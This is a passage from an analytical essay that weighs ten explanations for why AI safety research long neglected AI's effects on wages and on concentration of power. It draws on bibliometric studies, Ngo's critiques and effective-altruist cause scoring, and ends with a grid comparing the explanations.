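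Alignment researchers answer that this argument is guilt by association. *Views on AI aren’t binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) reports their complaint that the label “TESCREAL” lumps distinct ideas together, and that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its early advocates believed. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, calls the beliefs loosely connected and questions whether the label is informative at all.

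The reply works if the question is whether AI is dangerous, because an idea's origins don't determine whether it is true. It works less well if the question is why a particular group adopted the idea, which history might well explain. To show that it does, Gebru and Torres would need evidence that people who held these beliefs chose different problems from similar people who did not. This is difficult because the donors they list support different things. Andreessen has paid for campaigns against strict AI rules, while Tallinn's fund has asked for work on monopolies and discrimination. Transhumanists also differed in their politics, and one of them, James Hughes, was a socialist.

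The paper is also mainly about a broader question than why safety researchers studied one danger and not another. Globaia, which publishes a simplified guide to it, notes that the paper's claim concerns the ideologies driving the race to build AGI, and that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to those ideologies.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers grew from 0.5% of the total to 6.4% and overtook ethics papers. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities.

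Part of this result follows from the definitions. Each paper could go into only one class, and the instructions assigned discrimination to ethics, and assigned misalignment, misuse and loss of control to safety. A paper mainly about racist outputs would count as ethics even if its authors called it safety research. This is close to the narrow definition that Harding and Kirk-Giannini criticise. Another of the study's findings depends less on these definitions. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three described racial harm in the language of safety. This shows that the two communities use different vocabularies, but it doesn't show that eugenics is the reason.

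### A community that trains its own members

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation that depends less on distant history. It describes AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. It examines four of the community's activities: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions.

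Their paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who wants to use technology responsibly. The student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows debates on the forums, and takes a job building language models while spending evenings reading research posted by other forum members. The community supplies the reading, the career plan and an idea of what makes a good research question, without anyone having to persuade the student of anything political. Donors such as the FTX Future Fund paid for many of the organisations involved.

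This explains well why a list of problems outlives the people who wrote it, but not why the first members wrote that list. Ahmed and colleagues also studied one community in depth, so they have no comparison group. Economists have their own prizes, favourite journals and career ladders, and many of them study wages, so these institutions alone don't keep a field away from that topic.

The community's isolation was only partly its own choice. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes David Krueger recalling that most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently. People whom universities would not hire or publish had a reason to build their own institutions. A reader commented on the article that the charge of insularity was out of date, since most researchers who go through MATS, a training programme for newcomers to the field, now publish at mainstream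 conferences. The reader added that the charge applies much less to governance research.

### Multiplying by the future

Müller and Spielkamp write for AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates how companies and governments use algorithms. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, they say they take long-term risks seriously, but they blame a style of reasoning based on a calculation that they think makes it impossible to prioritise present harms.

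In Bostrom's 2013 version, at least 10¹⁶ people might live on Earth if it stays habitable for another billion years. Cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is then worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸, or 100 million, expected lives. By this calculation, a reform that helps 100,000 workers today is worth less than that cut in risk, even if the reform is certain to succeed and the size of the cut is a guess.

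Müller and Spielkamp object that the probabilities come from expert opinion about something unprecedented, so multiplying them gives a false impression of precision. They also think the method favours disasters with short, simple causes. For example, human rights abuses could weaken democracy, which could then fail to cope with a later threat to human survival. That chain has more steps than "a machine kills everyone", so it is harder to model and forecasters may leave it out. Müller and Spielkamp acknowledge that someone would have to test whether this bias exists.

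One argument is that AI companies benefit from a focus on superintelligence because it costs them nothing now. In this view, either the companies keep control of their systems and make money, or they lose control, everyone dies, and profits no longer matter.

Müller and Spielkamp have weaker evidence that attention and money moved away from present harms. They cite Open Philanthropy's large spending on AI safety, but its funders, Moskovitz and Tuna, might otherwise have spent that money on malaria or pandemics. Müller and Spielkamp also mention in a footnote that two longtermist writers put AI-enabled autocracy on a list of grand challenges in 2025, so thinking about the far future evidently doesn't prevent people from worrying about power.

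### Keeping politics out of arguments

A community could also avoid political subjects because it distrusts political argument. In "Politics is the Mind-Killer", a post from February 2007, Yudkowsky compared political debate to a war in which arguments are soldiers, and people who know which side they are on feel they must support every argument for it. He did not call politics unimportant, but he advised writers who wanted to teach clear thinking to take their examples from elsewhere or, if they needed a political one, to use a historical case such as Louis XVI.

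Three months later, on the same blog, Hanson compared policy debates to a tug-of-war. Thousands of people already pull on each end of the rope, so one more person makes little difference, and that person probably knows no better than the others which side should win. He recommended pulling the rope sideways, by proposing changes that neither side has thought about and few people will resist.

In 2007 the minimum wage already had many people arguing on each side, while hardly anyone had an opinion about who should control a superintelligence. Hanson's advice is therefore a reason to avoid the wage debate but study concentration of power, so it can explain only one of the two gaps. The norm also didn't stop Yudkowsky from discussing economic policy in his 2013 post on unemployment.

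Ngo thinks the community still gives up clear political thinking for the sake of conformity. In a list of its current mistakes, quoted in the LessWrong post *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, he compares this to how alignment researchers once adopted the vocabulary of mainstream machine learning to win acceptance. His example in *What just happened?* reverses the usual complaint about libertarian founders. He says rationalists paid little attention to censorship by internet platforms because it mostly affected right-wingers whom the community found distasteful.

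Ngo makes a similar charge against the companies. An early Anthropic paper on training a "harmless" assistant took its main examples from gender bias, insulting words for mentally ill people, and opinions on gay marriage. Ngo reads this as political control presented as safety. Silva, by contrast, finds that safety research almost ignores race. The two complaints are compatible, because Ngo describes how companies train products and Silva counts conference papers. If Ngo is right, the left-leaning majority created a gap of its own, but the wish to protect a brand from scandal would explain the companies' behaviour about as well as ideology does.

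### How scoring drops a crowded problem

Effective altruists often choose causes by scale, neglectedness and tractability, the same three tests that Open Philanthropy used. 80,000 Hours helped to popularise a version that scores them in that order and multiplies the results:

value of an extra $1 million = value of solving the whole problem × percentage increase in resources × share of the problem solved by each 1% increase

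The invented figures below apply this to two problems of equal importance. Progress on wages is assumed to be five times easier.

| | Effects of AI on wages | Control of superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of solving it | 100 | 100 |
| Current yearly spending | $500 million | $5 million |
| Increase from another $1 million | 0.2% | 20% |
| Share solved by each 1% increase | 0.1% | 0.02% |
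| Share solved by the $1 million | 0.02% | 0.4% |
| **Value of the $1 million** | **0.02** | **0.4** |

The extra million does 20 times as much good on superintelligence, so a funder who follows the scores will fund that instead of wages. This result is due to neglectedness alone. If the world spent only $5 million on wages, as it does on superintelligence, the extra million would solve 2% of the wage problem and do five times as much good there as on superintelligence. The funder needs no opinion about markets or unions, and may even think wages matter more to most people alive today.

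However, the answer depends on how broadly the problem is defined. Suppose the funder considers only what would happen to wages if machines could do nearly everything. Say solving this problem is worth 20 instead of 100, and it is as hard as controlling superintelligence and receives $1 million a year. Another $1 million would double the spending and solve 2% of the problem, for a value of 0.4, the same as for superintelligence. A funder who asked about "AI and jobs" in general would have missed this. Somebody has to decide which question to score, and prior beliefs can influence that choice without anyone noticing.

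The theory that problems were chosen by scoring them on criteria such as neglectedness and tractability fits Karnofsky's 2016 explanation of why Open Philanthropy gave effects on workers lower priority than accidents and misuse. It is a poor explanation for why so few researchers studied concentration of power, because the shortage of researchers should have given the subject a high score for neglectedness. However, a low score for tractability could have cancelled that out.

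Scoring can't explain the earliest choices either, since MIRI does not seem to have picked its research this way. In *What just happened?*, Ngo recalls that Soares described its work in 2015 as looking for what people would still be unable to solve if the problem were much simpler. Ngo thinks explicit reasoning about impact became important only as effective altruists gained influence in the field. He also distrusts such reasoning, because the future could unfold in so many ways that a clever person can find one in which their preferred project is valuable. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, he adds that cost-effectiveness is of little use in AI safety because talented people are scarcer than money.

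### Extinction first, and how soon

Some people put extinction first without any scoring. When Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, was asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he answered that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter" (quoted in Silva). Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called replacement by digital intelligence a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination.

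People can compensate a worker who loses a job, or vote out a government that did nothing, but nobody can recover from extinction. That is a clear reason to study wages later, but a poor reason to ignore a dictatorship that AI makes permanent, since people couldn't recover from that either. Bostrom's definition of an existential risk includes the lasting loss of humanity's potential, and Dafoe put robust totalitarianism on his list of catastrophes in 2018.

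People can share these values and still disagree about the facts. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) suggests that researchers' priorities probably depend in part on how fast they expect AI to progress and whether they think anyone can usefully influence systems that don't exist yet. Bristow and colleagues similarly say that AI ethics and alignment researchers quarrel partly because the ethics researchers think an uncontrollable AI is extremely unlikely in the foreseeable future and the alignment researchers don't.

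Alignment researchers also disagree about how fast AI will advance. Yudkowsky set job losses aside because he thought a fast takeoff would leave no time for them. A fast takeoff would also leave a company no time to turn a commercial lead into political power, while a slow one would leave time for both. Ngo writes that events have vindicated Paul Christiano, who argued in 2018 for a much slower takeoff than Yudkowsky had predicted. If so, the field had a reason to reconsider jobs and power that was unrelated to any change in its members' politics.

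### What programmers can work on

Researchers tend to choose problems that suit their training. A programmer can measure how often a model cheats on a test, but would need years of new study to say anything useful about wage bargaining. Silva finds that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics, which researchers can use without interviewing anyone or observing a workplace.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes engineers' complaint that they can't do much with a demand for "justice" unless it specifies a change to the data, the architecture or the training. A demand to stop a model from exploiting its reward is easier to turn into an experiment.

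But computer scientists also built much of AI ethics. In a well-known early study, Joy Buolamwini and Gebru found that commercial software misjudged gender from faces most often for darker-skinned women. Roytburg and Miller found 2,959 papers purely on ethics and 2,874 purely on safety at the 12 AI conferences they examined. This suggests that people with technical training can take up either subject. Their training may still explain why researchers in both fields measured models more often than they studied labour markets or coups.

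Not every safety team consisted of conventional computer scientists. Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018, recalls that its technical safety team mainly hired people without traditional machine learning backgrounds, because so few specialists took AGI seriously. Those recruits could have brought other questions, but by then the team had a technical mission.

### Staying out of party politics

Advocates who need votes from both parties have a reason to avoid subjects identified with only one of them. A Republican senator who associates AI safety with unions and diversity training may stop listening before hearing about the risk of extinction. Bristow and colleagues point to climate change and Covid-19 as problems that societies handled worse once people's opinions about them became part of their political identity. They also report that some people in alignment dismissed the concerns of AI ethics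 as politically one-sided "pet issues".

A funder's fear for his reputation can have the same effect, and Moskovitz's foundation may be an example. But the timing limits how much this can explain. Neither Yudkowsky's work in 2001 nor "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in 2016 was an attempt to get a bill through Congress. Fear of partisanship makes more sense as a reason for caution after 2022, when the field had a presence in Washington and something to lose there.

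### Dependence on AI companies

Ngo argues in his 2026 series that alignment researchers grew close to the companies whose behaviour they should have questioned. In *What just happened?*, he calls the result "pragmatic alignment", meaning that people accepted almost any argument that building AI would help make it safe, and almost never accused anyone of misusing such arguments.

His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Christiano and others developed it partly as a first step towards supervising systems smarter than their makers. It also turned erratic language models into products that people would pay for. Ngo worked at OpenAI while colleagues were building WebGPT, a web-browsing model and direct predecessor of ChatGPT. He remembers one of its leaders presenting it as alignment research, apparently because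 a model that can look things up would be more honest.

If Ngo is right, research on the companies' power was neglected without anyone having to forbid it. Work that improved products attracted engineers, computing resources and prestige, while a study of how a chief executive might seize power had no sponsor within the companies. Ngo includes himself in this criticism, saying that prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI and that he avoided questioning Altman's argument that faster progress would be safer. He changed his mind only when he heard of Altman's plans to raise enormous sums for chip factories, which contradicted the argument.

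A commenter from ACS, a research group in Prague, said that in early 2023 the group had discussed several ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write out their reasoning, but chose not to publish them and worked on theory instead. The commenter said the group then had trouble keeping staff and raising money, and got almost no credit for what it had held back. The commenter doubted that most people could resist such incentives for long, because people's beliefs gradually shift to justify whatever is rewarded.

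*Did the alignment community underestimate its power* suggests that weakness could explain the same silence. If only 5% of a company's employees share a concern and they would need half to win a fight, public criticism may only reveal how few they are. By the post's count, the safety side won only the first and last of OpenAI's internal battles, Musk's departure and the struggle over its non-profit.

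Dependence on AI companies can't explain the early gaps. The Singularity Institute relied on donors, not on AI companies, yet in 2003 it dismissed Hibbard's questions about corporate power. Dependence also gives researchers no reason to avoid wages, which the companies now study themselves. And research on concentration of power has grown while ties to the companies have not obviously loosened. In another forum comment, Ngo describes Anthropic as implicitly the cultural and financial centre of effective altruism.

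### Two fields that seldom write together

The separation between AI safety and AI ethics may now keep the gaps open, whatever first caused it. Roytburg and Miller measured this separation through co-authorship. They collected 102,329 papers published from 2020 to 2025, picked out those that used terms from either field, and had a language model check the selection, which left 6,442. They then mapped the collaborations among the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers.

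In one study of co-authorship between AI safety and AI ethics researchers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. The figure was 73.5% for collaborations involving safety researchers and 68.2% for those involving ethics researchers. The overall figure can be higher than both because a collaboration between the fields counts against each of them but only once in the total. Out of 157 collaborations, for example, about 74 would be within safety, 57 within ethics and 26 between the two. If these researchers had chosen co-authors without regard to field, only about half of their collaborations would have stayed within one field.

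The existing links between the fields depend on very few people. About 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of these links. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors from the map, the share of collaborations within a single field rose to 90.7%.

The divide may be less sharp than these numbers suggest. Just over half of the 4,564 authors had used terms from both fields, so Roytburg and Miller classed them as mixed. The three percentages are consistent with each other if every collaborator counted was on one side or the other. In that case, the calculation either left out the mixed authors or assigned them to a side, and either choice could make the gap look wider.

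Bristow and colleagues explain how such a divide can harden through what political scientists call ideological sorting. People's opinions on separate questions cluster by camp, so anyone who knows a person's view on one question thinks they can guess the rest. In the caricature, a person in ethics worries about bias and workers, thinks the causes are social and considers AI overhyped. A person in alignment worries about extinction, thinks the problem is technical and believes the hype. Real people mix these opinions, and both groups support many of the same regulations.

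Sorting into camps could preserve the gaps even if everyone involved voted the same way. Once wages and discrimination are seen as ethics topics, a safety researcher who takes them up may seem to have switched sides. Each camp also loses the members who could explain it to the other. Bristow and colleagues do see a difference in values, since alignment's agenda is mostly utilitarian and the ethics agenda gives priority to the worst off. But that is a disagreement about whose interests come first, not about the size of government.

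### Ten explanations and four facts

The grid compares each explanation with what happened. "Expected" means the explanation gives a reason to expect the fact, "neutral" means it gives no reason either way, and "awkward" means the fact counts against it.

| Explanation | Libertarian beginnings | Left-leaning majority later | Gaps continued after that shift | More work on power and jobs since 2024 |
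| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Libertarian politics | Expected | Neutral | Awkward: the gaps should have narrowed | Awkward: it came over a decade after the shift |
| Utopian beliefs about technology | Expected: Extropianism is one of the seven | Neutral | Expected: the beliefs outlasted the libertarians | Awkward: insiders began much of it |
| A closed community | Neutral | Neutral | Expected: newcomers learn the founders' problems | Awkward: insiders changed subject |
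| Avoiding political argument | Neutral | Neutral | Expected for jobs, awkward for power | Awkward, unless the norm weakened |
| Cause scoring | Neutral | Neutral | Expected for jobs, awkward for power | Expected for power, awkward for jobs |
| Extinction first | Neutral | Neutral | Expected for jobs, less so for power | Awkward: the fear of extinction remains |
| Technical training | Neutral | Neutral | Expected | Expected for hidden loyalties, neutral for jobs |
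| Fear of partisanship | Neutral | Neutral | Expected only after about 2022 | Awkward: campaigners now work with unions |
| Dependence on companies | Neutral | Neutral | Expected for company power, neutral for jobs | Awkward: ties to Anthropic remain close |
| Expecting a fast takeoff | Neutral | Neutral | Expected | Expected: progress was more gradual |

The first two columns barely distinguish the explanations, because most of the explanations concern what people studied, not who they were. The third column is an easy test, since critics and insiders proposed most of these explanations to account for the gaps. The fourth is harder, and most of the explanations do badly on it.

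The expectation of a fast takeoff explains the gaps best, though that story is easy to tell in hindsight, and the AI companies became rich and powerful over the same years. More than one explanation could also be true. Researchers could have chosen the first problems because of what they believed about takeoff, and a community that trained its own members could have kept working on those problems after the belief weakened. That would help explain why the change took so long.

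Christiano's record fits the takeoff explanation well. He argued for a slow takeoff a year before he published *What failure looks like*, which describes failing institutions. Researchers could check whether others in the field followed the same order by comparing when each stopped expecting a sudden jump with when each began writing about power or work.
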